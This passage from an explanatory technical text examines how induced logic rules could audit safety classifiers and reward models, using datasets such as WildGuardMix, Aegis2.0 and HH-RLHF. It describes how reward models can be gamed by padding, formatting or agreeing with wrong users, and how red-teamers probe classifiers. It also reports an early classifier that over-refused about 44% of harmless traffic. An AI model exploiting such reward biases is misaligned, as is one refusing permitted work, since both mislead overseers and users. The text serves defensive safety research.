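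Chatterji and colleagues describe a case in which correct logic was applied to wrong facts. A user asked how to obtain another person's official record, a request that XSTest labels unsafe. The language model put the probability that the request was harmful at 0.060 and that the response gave harmful instructions at 0.107. The logic program multiplied these to get 0.006 and left the response alone. Because the intermediate numbers were visible, the team could trace the failure to the predicates and suggest new ones, such as whether the user has authorisation. They also acknowledge that the label is debatable, since the response only directed the user to the appropriate government office.

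Small errors in predicates add up. If a rule has four conditions and the model judges each correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all four judgements are correct is

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

Suppose a rule requires four conditions, and each is independently detected with 95% accuracy. The rule then misses 19% of the cases where all four hold. False alarms are rarer. When only three conditions hold, the rule fires wrongly about 4% of the time. Joining alternatives with "or" makes false alarms more likely, because one false detection is enough to satisfy the group. GAVEL's rule for romance scams includes a group of eight alternatives. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false detection, at least one would be falsely detected in 34% of conversations where none was present.

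The errors may well not be independent, since one model usually judges every condition and a cleverly worded text could mislead it about several at once. If the model is 95% accurate on each of four conditions, the chance that it judges all four correctly ranges from 80%, if the errors never coincide, to 95%, if they always do.

Such errors would also interfere with Golem's learning. An rlgg contains `refuses(R)` only if the facts record a refusal for every example in the group. Suppose two positive examples really share four conditions. At 95% accuracy, the chance that all eight facts, four per example, are present is 0.95⁸, or 66%, so about a third of such pairs would lose at least one shared condition. If losing that condition makes the clause cover a negative example, Golem discards the clause, even though the underlying rule was correct.

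A narrow predicate is easier to test than a whole safety classifier. People can usually agree on whether a response refuses a request, even if they disagree about whether it is harmful. If a predicate is about 95% accurate, an auditor can measure its accuracy to within roughly two percentage points by hand-labelling 400 randomly chosen responses. If the predicate is unreliable, the auditor can replace it and keep the rest of the rule.

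This works only if the predicate is narrow. PL-Guard's simplest vocabulary has four predicates, one of which is whether the request asks for harmful, illegal, abusive or dangerous instructions. Testing that predicate is almost as hard as testing the original classifier. Narrower predicates mean more work, since 16 of them at 400 hand-made judgements each require 6,400 judgements. The benefit is also uncertain. When Chatterji and colleagues went from four predicates to 16, harmful answers fell from 2.0% to 0.5% of the 200 unsafe prompts, or three fewer responses. Going to 24 made no further difference.

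The test responses also have to resemble those the predicate will be used on. A detector that recognises 95% of ordinary refusals may do much worse on text written to make it fail. Even perfect scores on every predicate would not have revealed the problem with the official record if the missing condition was authorisation, because no predicate for authorisation existed.

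## What induced rules can show about safety classifiers

Some safety datasets, such as *WildGuardMix*, which is used to train guards, already contain labels that Golem could use as predicates. *WildGuard* (2024) describes the dataset's 86,759 training items, 37,976 of which pair a prompt with a response. The labels on these pairs record whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response refuses and whether the response is harmful. An auditor could give Golem the refusal labels as background knowledge and have it learn which responses are harmless.

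No published study appears to have used Golem or any other ILP program to audit a safety classifier. The closest is *Towards an ILP Application in Machine Ethics* (Dyoub and Costantini, 2020), which reports preliminary tests of programs that learn rules for ethical conduct in online customer service. *LiSA* (2026) describes a guard that organises occasional user reports into reusable structure without retraining, but does not present this as ILP. Published label counts are still enough to derive what Golem would do with WildGuardMix without running it.

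### The refusal rule

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, counted the labels on the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts:

| | Labelled unharmful | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 10,651 | 0 |
| Compliance | 2,294 | 8,341 |

If the concept to learn is `unharmful(R)`, there are 12,945 positive examples and 8,341 negative ones. About 82% of the positives are refusals, so the chance that none of Golem's eight random pairs consists of two refusals is only about one in 8,000. The rlgg of two refusals contains `refusal(R)`, so it cannot cover a negative example. If refusal is the only predicate, Golem returns

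`unharmful(R) :- refusal(R).`

This rule covers 10,651 positives and no negatives, so Golem doesn't need to keep any further condition. If refusal is the only predicate, the other 2,294 positives are indistinguishable from the harmful responses, so Golem would list them as bare facts.

A richer vocabulary would not necessarily improve the rule. Suppose the user also records whether each response gives dangerous instructions, and that none of the refusals does. The rlgg of the refusals is then

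`unharmful(R) :- refusal(R), dangerous_instructions(R, no).`

This is a better rule, but negative-based reduction would shorten it to the worse one. Every negative example fails the condition about refusal, so Golem can delete the condition about instructions. Golem could not delete `refusal(R)` instead, because some harmful responses give no instructions. One such response in the dataset, a passage that stereotypes Japanese people as workaholics, is a near miss because it fails only the refusal condition.

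The same gap appears elsewhere if the auditor asks Golem to learn `harmful(R)` and supplies a predicate for compliance. All 8,341 harmful responses comply, so every clause for them initially includes `complies(R)`. Golem has to keep that condition whenever some refusal meets all the others. For example, "I can't help you build a bomb" mentions a weapon, so a rule based on mentions of weapons would also need `complies(R)` to exclude it. A reader who saw the resulting rule, "a response is harmful if it complies and mentions a weapon", would have to ask whether a response can be harmful without complying.

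### Why the count is exactly zero

The labeling method may explain the empty cell in the table. For most of the pairs, the *WildGuard* team asked several language models both to refuse and to comply with each prompt, then had GPT-4 label the responses. The team's published GPT-4 prompt asks about harm only if the response is not a refusal. If the team used that prompt for the training labels, no refusal could have been labeled harmful, whatever its content. The rule would then be true of the labels because the prompt skips the harm question for refusals, much as the asthma rule was true of the hospital records because asthma patients received intensive care.

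Refusal is also easier to judge than harm. When people checked 500 of GPT-4's labels, they agreed with 95% of the refusal labels and 82% of the response harm labels. On a separate test set, three people labelled each response, and their agreement was 0.72 for refusal and 0.50 for harm, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Refusal is therefore a good predicate to give Golem, though auditors may be tempted to use it in place of a judgement about harm.

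### What a reader has to notice

The instructions for the people who labelled the test set treat refusal (whether a response does what the user asked) and harm (what the response contains) as separate questions. A response that helps with some parts of a request and declines others counts as a refusal, and it also counts as harmful if the part it carries out is harmful.

A reader who knows this definition can find the fault in the rule by asking what a harmful refusal would look like. Someone who sees only `refusal(R)` may well approve the rule, because the word suggests that the user got nothing. Under the instructions, a response that declines but then answers anyway counts as compliance, so it would not contradict the rule. It could contradict a rule based on a list of refusal phrases, because it would match the list and be counted as a refusal.

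The missing negative examples are refusals labeled harmful. A single response that declines part of a request but gives dangerous instructions for the rest would rule out `unharmful(R) :- refusal(R)`. This response fails only the condition about instructions, so Golem would have to keep that condition. It would still have to keep the refusal condition because of the stereotyping passage. If no predicate distinguished the new example from safe refusals, Golem would have to discard any clause that covered it, and the auditor would learn that the vocabulary was too small.

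The repaired rule would still accept a partial refusal that contains a stereotype. WildGuardMix divides harm into 13 subcategories, so an auditor might supply a predicate and a counterexample for each. Suppose each counterexample contains only one kind of harm, and every harmful response contains at least one of the 13. Golem then has to keep all 13 content conditions. Those conditions exclude every negative on their own, so Golem deletes `refusal(R)`. The rule becomes "a response is unharmful if it contains none of these kinds of harm", which also covers the 2,294 harmless responses that comply.

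An exception may be easier to read than a condition with the value "no". *FOLD-R++* (2021) describes a program that learns default rules with exceptions, a form that Golem's Horn clauses do not allow. It could express the partly repaired rule as

`unharmful(R) :- refusal(R), not dangerous_instructions(R).`

Here "not" means that nothing in the facts or rules shows that the response contains dangerous instructions. A reader of such a rule may naturally ask what other exceptions it should have.

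WildGuard's training set does include near misses for its other two labels. Some are harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "fire away with questions in a debate". Others are responses that comply but contain warnings, included because an early classifier had mistaken such responses for refusals. Someone had anticipated these confusions or seen them in the classifier's errors. The table of counts shows no similar attempt to separate refusal from harmlessness.

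### More kinds of safe response

Another dataset, *Aegis2.0* (2025), reduces the imbalance but doesn't supply the counterexamples. It has 17,368 pairs of prompts and responses. The model that wrote most of the responses complied with many harmful requests, so the team had a second model write 5,200 safe responses. Some of these refuse, and others offer different help, explain likely consequences, give educational information or steer the conversation towards a safer topic.

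The team's policy is to label every refusal as safe. If the labels follow that policy, Golem would find the refusal rule in Aegis2.0 as well. No negative example would contradict the rule even if `refusal(R)` meant only an outright refusal, but the rule would then cover a smaller share of the safe responses, and Golem would need another rule for responses that change the subject.

Feng and colleagues found that guards trained on unbalanced data were less reliable at recognising harmful responses containing refusal language than guards trained on Aegis2.0 data. The refusal rule predicts this kind of error but not the difference between the datasets. Golem rejects a rule only when negative examples contradict it, whereas a neural network's training also depends on how often a pattern occurs. More varied safe responses can therefore weaken the network's reliance on refusal language without changing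 Golem's rule. An auditor relying only on the rule would consider both datasets equally risky.

Ordinary test scores would not have settled the matter either. *Aegis2.0* reports F1, which combines the share of harmful texts a guard model catches with the share of texts it flags that are actually harmful. Training without the 5,200 safe responses lowered the average F1 on other teams' benchmarks only from 0.808 to 0.803, and raised F1 on responses in the paper's own test set from 0.866 to 0.876. Someone who chose training data by the second score would have left out the safe responses.

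Aegis2.0 also shows how labels can create the opposite fault. Its annotators labelled whole conversations, so a conversation could be unsafe because of the prompt even if the response was a perfectly good refusal. Using those labels for the responses would make the following rule true:

`unsafe(R) :- replies_to(R, P), unsafe_prompt(P).`

Each response has one prompt, so the rule is determinate and Golem could learn it. A reader would see immediately that it contains no condition on the response's content. The team avoided the problem by having three language models label the responses separately in conversations that people had marked unsafe. When it trained a version of the guard without those labels, the F1 score for responses fell from 0.753 to 0.511 on one benchmark and from 0.789 to 0.521 on another.

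### Why not just count?

Feng and colleagues found the refusal pattern by counting combinations of two labels, which takes a line or two of code and no logic programming. Golem would have needed the same refusal labels, so someone would still have had to think that refusal might matter.

Counting was the better method for this pattern because the table shows how many examples support the rule, and Golem's clause does not. Counting also works when a rule has exceptions. In GR-Train, the other dataset that Feng and colleagues counted, 114 of 19,750 refusals carry a harmful label, enough for Golem to reject the rule under its default settings.

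Relational rules could be more useful when the fault depends on how parts of a conversation relate to each other. Suppose a user asks for a packing list and a threatening letter. One response includes the list but not the letter, and another does the reverse. Only the first is harmless, but both are partial refusals of the same harmful prompt, so in a table of prompt harm, refusal and response harm, they differ only in response harm.

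Golem could separate them if the facts recorded which task was harmful and which one the response refused:

`unharmful(R) :- replies_to(R, P), harmful_task(P, T), refuses_task(R, T).`

In English, a response is unharmful if it refuses the harmful task in its prompt. The repeated variable T means that the refused task and the task in the prompt are the same. The rlgg would produce this variable in the same way as for sarin and ricin, so nobody has to tell Golem that the two tasks should match.

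The WildGuard team generated conversations in which the user asks for several things and the response declines one of them. Golem could learn the rule if each prompt had only one harmful task, because the rule would then meet Golem's determinacy requirement.

The cross-tabulation objection still applies to this example, because someone could add a column for "refused the harmful task" and count as before. Kietz's result about determinate clauses implies that a program could generate such columns automatically. But a person who adds the column by hand has already thought of the pattern. Searching every combination also takes more work than checking one suspicion, since 16 yes-or-no predicates give 696 combinations of one, two or three. An ILP program does this search and returns a few clauses, although a decision tree could do much the same once the columns exist.

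Some practical evidence suggests that relations between prompts and responses matter. Anthropic, an AI company, used to screen prompts and responses with separate classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared these with a classifier that reads each response together with its prompt. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older system and two in 226,000 queries to the newer one, so the rate fell by about half. The newer rate is based on only two weaknesses, but a later version that also read prompts and responses together had nearly the same rate, with five in 569,000 queries. These classifiers are neural networks, so the comparison supports using relational information but doesn't show that Golem would find the right relations.

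### Written policies

A developer can also start with readable rules instead of inducing them. Anthropic trains its guards from a constitution, which is a list in ordinary language of what they should permit and restrict. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, give an example about chemical weapons. It permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts help with acquiring controlled chemicals. The team turns the list into a classifier in four steps:

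1. A language model trained to be helpful, but not to avoid harm, writes queries for the categories and then harmful and harmless responses to them.
2. Another language model filters out accidental refusals.
3. The team adds translations, paraphrases and other variations, along with automatically generated attempts to get past the classifier.
4. It trains a language model on these texts, together with a pool of harmless ones.

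Golem induces rules from labelled examples, whereas this method generates labelled examples from a constitution of written rules and then trains a neural network on them. Sharma and colleagues write that the constitution makes the classifiers' "intended behavior" interpretable. It does not describe what the network learned, which may include patterns in the generated texts that nobody wrote into the constitution.

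An early version of the classifier refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The team had chosen a design and thresholds that put blocking attacks ahead of allowing harmless requests, so the high refusal rate is not evidence that the network had learned a wrong rule. But nobody could have predicted that rate by reading the constitution. For a later classifier aimed at chemical weapons, the team expanded the list of harmless categories, reset the thresholds and changed the training, and that classifier raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points.

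The newer system still learns from texts generated from a constitution. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a 0.05% refusal rate on harmless queries over a month of use. The system's first stage is a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations, similar in form to the logistic regression in the pneumonia project. Doctors could find the weight for asthma in that regression and change it, but an activation has no such name, so reading its weight reveals very little.

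*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the constitutional method to guards whose weights anyone can download. Its constitution has 46 policies and 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the team generated harmless prompts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intention. These prompts are near misses for rules such as "a prompt is harmful if it mentions a weapon", and the team could produce them without waiting for a reader to notice each gap. These near misses would not repair the refusal rule, because HaloGuard 1.0 screens only prompts.

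Across seven benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard model misses an average of 9.5% of the prompts labeled harmful. The team attributes most of these apparent misses to wrong benchmark labels. A reader of the constitution cannot check that explanation, or find the real misses, without running the model.

A constitution would still make Golem's rules easier to audit, because it gives the reader something to compare them with. Suppose Golem returned the rule that long responses are harmful, as it could in the poison recipe example. No category in the constitution mentions length, so the reader would know that the condition came from the generated texts, and could ask for short harmful responses and long harmless ones before anyone trained the classifier.

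## What induced rules can show about reward models

Safety datasets mostly label single texts. The preference pairs that train reward models show which of two responses was preferred, but not why or by how much.

### From pairs to scores

Most reward models turn such pairs into scores with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to a prompt, the probability that a judge prefers A is

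P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference between scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every score would not change the result.

Training lowers the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all pairs. A pair contributes 0.13 if the winner scores two points higher than the loser and 2.13 if it scores two points lower, so the pairs the model ranks wrongly have the most influence.

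Even a very small difference in score can matter when a developer uses the scores. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example about why leaves change colour. On the reward model FsfairX, a long answer with bold text and an invented "autumn hormone" scored −3.0312, while a short correct answer scored −3.0468. The formula converts that difference to a 50.4% preference for the wrong answer. But a developer who trains another model on whichever response scores higher would choose the wrong one every time.

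### Preference as a relation to learn

As with the drug pairs, it is natural to have Golem learn a comparison, `preferred(A, B)`. If a judge preferred r1 to r2, then `preferred(r1, r2)` is a positive example and `preferred(r2, r1)` is a negative one. The background facts might include `correct(r1)` and `longer(r1, r2)`. The head of the rule already contains variables for both responses, so conditions like these introduce no new variables and satisfy Golem's determinacy restriction.

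If the longer response won every time, Golem could return

`preferred(A, B) :- longer(A, B).`

A reader needs no training to see what is wrong with this. Anyone could make a bad answer win by padding it.

Golem would rarely find such a clean rule, though. If a shorter response is preferred even once, the reversed pair is a negative example that the length rule covers, and Golem rejects the rule under its default settings. Real data contain many such pairs. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports that in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of about 169,000 pairs, preferred responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Golem's noise setting would probably not help here, because the length rule would be wrong almost as often as it was right.

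A neural reward model can still learn the tendency. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that reward models amplify a mild imbalance in length into a strong correlation between length and reward. So an auditor who found no length rule in the human labels could not conclude that the reward model ignores length. (Searches that allow exceptions, such as *UNMASK* (2026), do find length thresholds and refusal phrases in preference data.)

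The most useful test cases are exceptions to the induced rule. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a benchmark of 1,000 pairs from a public collection of human preferences, in which the judge's choice conflicts with length or heavy formatting. When the shorter response won, reversing the pair produces a negative example, because it marks the longer response as preferred when it was not. These examples would eliminate the rule that the longer response wins.

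### Five reward models measured

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. To test the effect of length, they had a language model solve school maths problems many times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The same model then padded the correct solution. On average, the incorrect solutions had 184 words, the unpadded correct ones 171 and the padded ones 477. Padding should not change whether a reward model scores the correct solution above the incorrect one.

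In a second test, the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model otherwise got right. The last column of the table shows how often the reward model then favoured the user's answer.

| Reward model | Correct solution wins, concise | Correct solution wins, padded | Sides with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 43.1% |
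| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 30.8% |

The length rule fits DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, fairly well. DeBERTa did no better than chance on concise solutions, but it chose the correct one 84% of the time after padding. The four newer models have the opposite fault and prefer shorter answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected. An auditor who tested only for a preference for longer answers would have missed the rule `preferred(A, B) :- shorter(A, B)`.

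Corrections applied after training can also overshoot. One method estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts that trend. When Shinoda and colleagues applied it to FsfairX, accuracy rose from 50% to 80% on pairs where the better answer had the plainer style, but fell from 88% to 60% on pairs where the better answer had the fancier style.

However, not every reward model has a length bias. On another benchmark, FsfairX chose correctly 95% of the time when the better answer was longer and 78% when it was not. For a reward model about ten times larger, the figures were 97% and 96%.

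Fein and colleagues also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. This made correct answers beat wrong ones less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. A hedge ought to help a wrong answer, but on multiple-choice maths questions Skywork-Llama-8B gave the hedged version of a wrong answer the higher score only 0.7% of the time. If two answers differ only in the hedge, the rule

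`preferred(A, B) :- direct(A), hedged(B).`

describes that model almost perfectly on those questions.

Another bias would be much harder to write as a rule. All five reward models gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text typical of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. A user could supply a predicate for "typical of this model", but computing it requires another language model, and few people would think to include it.

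A fault that can be stated in one line can still be hard to repair. To correct the length fault, the team took the average difference between the reward model's activations on padded and concise solutions, and removed that component from the activations. AllenAI-Llama-8B then chose the correct padded solution 75.5% of the time instead of 56.2%, with no loss on concise ones. The same method couldn't reduce agreement with wrong users without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

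### Explanations tested by rewriting

These tests covered biases that the researchers already suspected. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, had a language model propose explanations without a fixed list, and then tested each one on the reward model:

1. The explainer reads a prompt and two responses, and is told which one the reward model scored higher. It proposes short descriptions of what the reward model may have rewarded.
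2. Another language model adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring response, changing as little else as possible. The score should rise.
3. It also removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring response. The score should fall.
4. The explainer trains on the results, so that it learns to propose explanations that pass both tests.

One prompt asks for the solution to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is v = −1. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B gave 4.8 points to a wrong response that worked step by step to v = 24, and 2.4 points to another wrong response that only stated v = 4. One proposed explanation for the gap was the step-by-step working. Adding steps to the response that lacked them raised its score by 1.3 points, and removing the steps from the other lowered its score by 3.6.

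This is stronger evidence than a rule that fits the scores, because it shows what happens when someone changes the behaviour. But only 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' proposals passed both tests, depending on the models, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training. If rewriting moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter would pass.

From 50 response pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues drew six suspected faults. The reward model appeared to favour responses that

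- pad the same content with extra words;
- use more formal or technical language;
- repeat the user's own details back;
- mention related uses that nobody asked about;
- sound more decisive than the content justifies; or
- add precise-looking estimates of uncertainty.

The last of these shows why the choice of predicates matters. Fein's team found that a vague hedge lowers an answer's score, although they tested different reward models. A single predicate, `expresses_uncertainty(R)`, would cover both the vague hedge and the precise estimate, so it could hide two opposite effects.

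The team then used the suspected faults to make training data. They took pairs that people had judged, kept the better response, and rewrote the worse one to include one of the faults. In Golem's terms, reversing such a pair gives a negative example for a rule like "the more formal response wins". They retrained three reward models on these pairs and, for comparison, on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests whether reward models avoid giving responses undeserved points.

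| Reward model | Before | After ordinary data | After targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Most of RM-Mistral-7B's improvement on this test would have come from extra data of any kind. The targeted pairs made a clearer difference on a second bias benchmark, where the model's accuracy rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% after ordinary data. Its accuracy on a general test fell slightly, from 63.5% to 62.2%. GPT-5.5 helped group the explanations and pick out the suspicious ones, so the experiment does not test whether people reading them would notice the faults.

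### When two rules disagree

Suppose that Golem learned two sensible-looking rules from preference data:

`preferred(A, B) :- correct(A), wrong(B).`

`preferred(A, B) :- longer(A, B).`

A short correct answer beats a long wrong one under the upper rule and loses to it under the lower rule. Golem's clauses apply independently, so each answer beats the other, as two drugs could under the pyrimidine rule. Scores can't produce this result, because r(A) and r(B) cannot each be greater than the other.

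Golem could have returned both rules only if the training data contained no pair on which they disagree, since otherwise one rule would have covered a negative example. An auditor can use a program to search for such pairs and then have people label them. If people choose the short correct answer over the long wrong one, the length rule needs another condition, for example that both answers are correct or both are wrong.

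That repair puts correctness strictly ahead of length. Many preferences are trade-offs instead, and Horn clauses express those badly. Take a score that gives 2 points for a correct answer and 0.5 points for every 100 words:

| Response | Correctness | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Wrong, 300 words | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, 700 words | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

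The correct answer beats the 300-word wrong one and loses to the 700-word one. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a judge with these preferences would choose the correct answer 73% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. The order reverses when the wrong answer is 400 words longer, so the clauses need that number:

`preferred(A, B) :- correct(A), wrong(B), extra_words(B, A, D), below_400(D).`

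`preferred(A, B) :- wrong(A), correct(B), extra_words(A, B, D), above_400(D).`

Here `extra_words(B, A, D)` means that B has D more words than A. Other clauses have to cover pairs that are equally correct. The user has to supply thresholds such as the 400 as predicates, as King and colleagues did with "size below 3" in the drug data. The user would therefore have to guess the tradeoff between correctness and length before Golem could find it.

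More features make this much worse. Suppose politeness is worth another 0.5 points. Correctness and politeness can each favour A, B or neither, which makes nine cases. Each case has its own threshold, from 500 words in A's favour to 500 in B's. Ten yes-or-no features produce up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, cases, while the score needs only 11 weights.

Rules have an advantage when a preference should be absolute. If a weighted score gives uncapped credit for length, enough extra words will outweigh any fixed penalty, even one for dangerous instructions. A clause can rule out dangerous instructions at any length. The weights in this example are also easy to audit, since anyone can work out that 400 extra words add as much to the score as a correct answer.

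### Trees with scores at the leaves

One compromise is to keep readable conditions but have them lead to a score. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, did this for programs that learn to control a moving object. The learner uses judgements about which of two runs was better to build a tree of tests such as "is the altitude below 50?" Each leaf holds a number of points, and a run's score is the sum of its points over time. Each path through the tree reads like a Golem clause but ends in a number, so two runs can never each beat the other. The learner also chooses the thresholds from the data.

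*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) measured the loss in performance on three simulated flying tasks, with 1,000 preferences for each. The preferences came from a program that applied a known reward formula, so the team could compare each learned reward with the true one. In the table, 0 means a pilot program trained on the learned reward did as well as one given the true formula, and 1 means it did no better than random flying. Each figure is the median of ten runs.

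| Task | Neural network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Follow another aircraft in formation | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase a turning aircraft | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 |

The trees had about 20 leaves and did slightly worse than the networks on every task. On two tasks they predicted the direction of the preferences better, but the resulting pilots still flew worse. Accuracy on preference pairs is therefore an incomplete measure of a reward model.

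The best tree for the chase task had 17 leaves. It correctly gave low scores below an altitude of 50, but it had not learned that the ideal distance from the other aircraft was 20, because the smallest distance in any of its tests was 43.3. Bewley and colleagues also traced the altitude penalty back to the labels. They found 49 comparisons between runs that reached the low-altitude leaf and runs that reached the neighbouring one, and in all 49 the run that stayed higher was preferred. A developer who doubted the penalty could check those comparisons one by one.

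Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, found a missing condition of the kind that Golem's reduction produces. The task was to balance a pole on a moving cart while keeping the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. Their tree had only three tests, and a reader could see that it rewarded an upright pole but had no clear limit on the cart's position. In the training runs the pole usually fell long before the cart went too far, so the labels contained little evidence of the limit. A control program trained on this reward still performed about as well as one trained on a neural reward when the cart started near the centre, so an ordinary test would have missed the fault.

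In their trees, readability also conflicts with ease of training. Each test gives a probability of going left or right, and averaging over all the leaves produces a smooth reward that is easier to learn from, but it also means that every leaf affects every score. Using only the most likely leaf makes the decision traceable but the reward coarser. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) rejects tests that combine many features because they are far harder to read than tests on a single feature.

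None of these trees scored text. A tree that scored chat responses would also need named features, and it could only approximate a steady trade-off, such as half a point per 100 words, by splitting length into many steps.

### Weights on named features

For text, the closest readable alternative is a weighted sum of scores. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used Claude to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 questions about a response, such as whether it overstates certainty, and kept the 89 that were relevant to their experiments. A language model scores each response on every question and also ranks the responses. A regression then finds the weights that best reproduce the rankings.

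They did this with three language models. For Gemma 3 12B, the weight on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was positive, although the constitution discourages it. The fault was visible in one number, much like the asthma weight in the pneumonia regression. The team replaced the positive weight with a penalty and trained Gemma on the responses that now scored highest. Gemma's ratings of a text then depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. This was also true of arguments, although the training texts were only poems and maths solutions. Some dependence remained, partly because the language model's sycophancy scores are imprecise.

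A missing predicate for poisons hid a fault from the auditor in the earlier example, but a missing feature can also keep a reward model from learning a fault. In another experiment, the team altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Neural reward models passed the bias on to the models trained with them, while the weighted sums passed on very little. One of the 89 questions covers whether a response treats people differently because of who they are, but none covers which gender benefits. The regression therefore had no direct way to reward the stereotype, though it could still have used other features that correlated with it.

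It is less clear how much accuracy the weighted sums lose. On prompts that set helpfulness against harm, the sums for two of the three language models agreed with neural reward models about as often as the neural reward models agreed with each other. Agreement was lower for the third language model and on the other tasks. These comparisons measure similarity to other reward models, which have their own biases, rather than accuracy on human choices. Gaebler and colleagues also trained only on the best of a fixed set of responses. In reinforcement learning, a model keeps producing new responses and is trained towards higher scores, so it could exploit any behaviour that the 89 questions leave out.

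Adding named features to a neural reward model can improve its accuracy, but the resulting model is only partly readable. When Oprea and Bâra added length, toxicity, refusal and similarity to the prompt, the share of HH-RLHF pairs that their best model ranked correctly rose from 72% to 83%. Length alone raised it to 75%, and toxicity alone to 78%. The formula has a weight for length, but the neural part also takes the text as input and can respond to its length, and further terms combine the two. Setting the visible weight to zero would therefore not necessarily remove the length bias.

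Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, instead compute the whole score as a weighted sum of features found inside the neural model. This avoids the hidden second route, because every contribution to the score passes through a feature with a visible weight. They also report better alignment results than with conventional reward models. But nobody chose these features in advance, so someone has to work out what each one responds to before interpreting its weight.

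## Whether a neural classifier follows the induced rule

An auditor can use induced rules to replace a neural guard, to study the labels that trained it, or to describe the guard itself. To replace the guard, the auditor learns rules from the labelled examples and screens texts with them. To study the labels, the auditor learns the same rules but keeps the guard in place. To describe the guard, the auditor runs it on a large set of texts and learns rules from its answers instead of the original labels.

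| Use of the rules | What the auditor learns | Do the rules make the decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the guard | How the new classifier works | Yes |
| Study the labels | What a classifier could have learned | Unknown until someone tests the guard |
| Describe the guard | How the guard usually answers | No, but the auditor can measure how often they match it |

Each use can produce human-readable rules, but none ensures that the reader will notice a fault. The uses differ in whether the rules determine the classifier's decisions. The pneumonia team studied the labels and inferred that its network had learned the asthma rule. The refusal rule in WildGuardMix also comes from labels. A guard trained on those labels might follow the rule, follow it only when a response opens with an apology, or ignore it.

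### What fidelity measures

If the rules describe a network, their fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two give the same answer. *Fairwashing* (2019) credits the measure to Craven and Shavlik and writes it as

fidelity = (1/|X|) Σ 𝟙[c(x) = b(x)]

where X is the set of inputs, b(x) is the network's answer, c(x) is the rules' answer, and 𝟙 is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

High fidelity can still leave a lot of room for faults. If the rules agree with a guard on 98% of 100,000 texts, they disagree on 2,000. A fault that affects 50 texts could lie entirely within those 2,000, and the rules would not reveal it. An auditor who measured fidelity on a random sample of 1,000 texts would have about a 60% chance of drawing none of the 50.

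The disagreements are still worth reading. If all 50 are among the 2,000 disagreements, an auditor who reads 100 disagreements at random has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one of the 50. But a fault that appears only in texts nobody has collected affects neither the fidelity figure nor the list of disagreements.

The disagreements may also be concentrated in one group of people. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 texts are in a minority dialect, and 1,500 of the 2,000 disagreements are on those texts. Fidelity is then 70% on the dialect texts and 99.5% on the others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) describes how a simple description can fit a network well for one group and badly for another. *Fairwashing* is about people who might exploit this gap by choosing rules that match a network closely overall but treat groups more equally than the network does.

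Fidelity is also different from accuracy. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted simple models to the outputs of neural networks that predict numbers. Some of these models matched their network closely but predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. Rules that describe a network well may therefore be a poor replacement for it.

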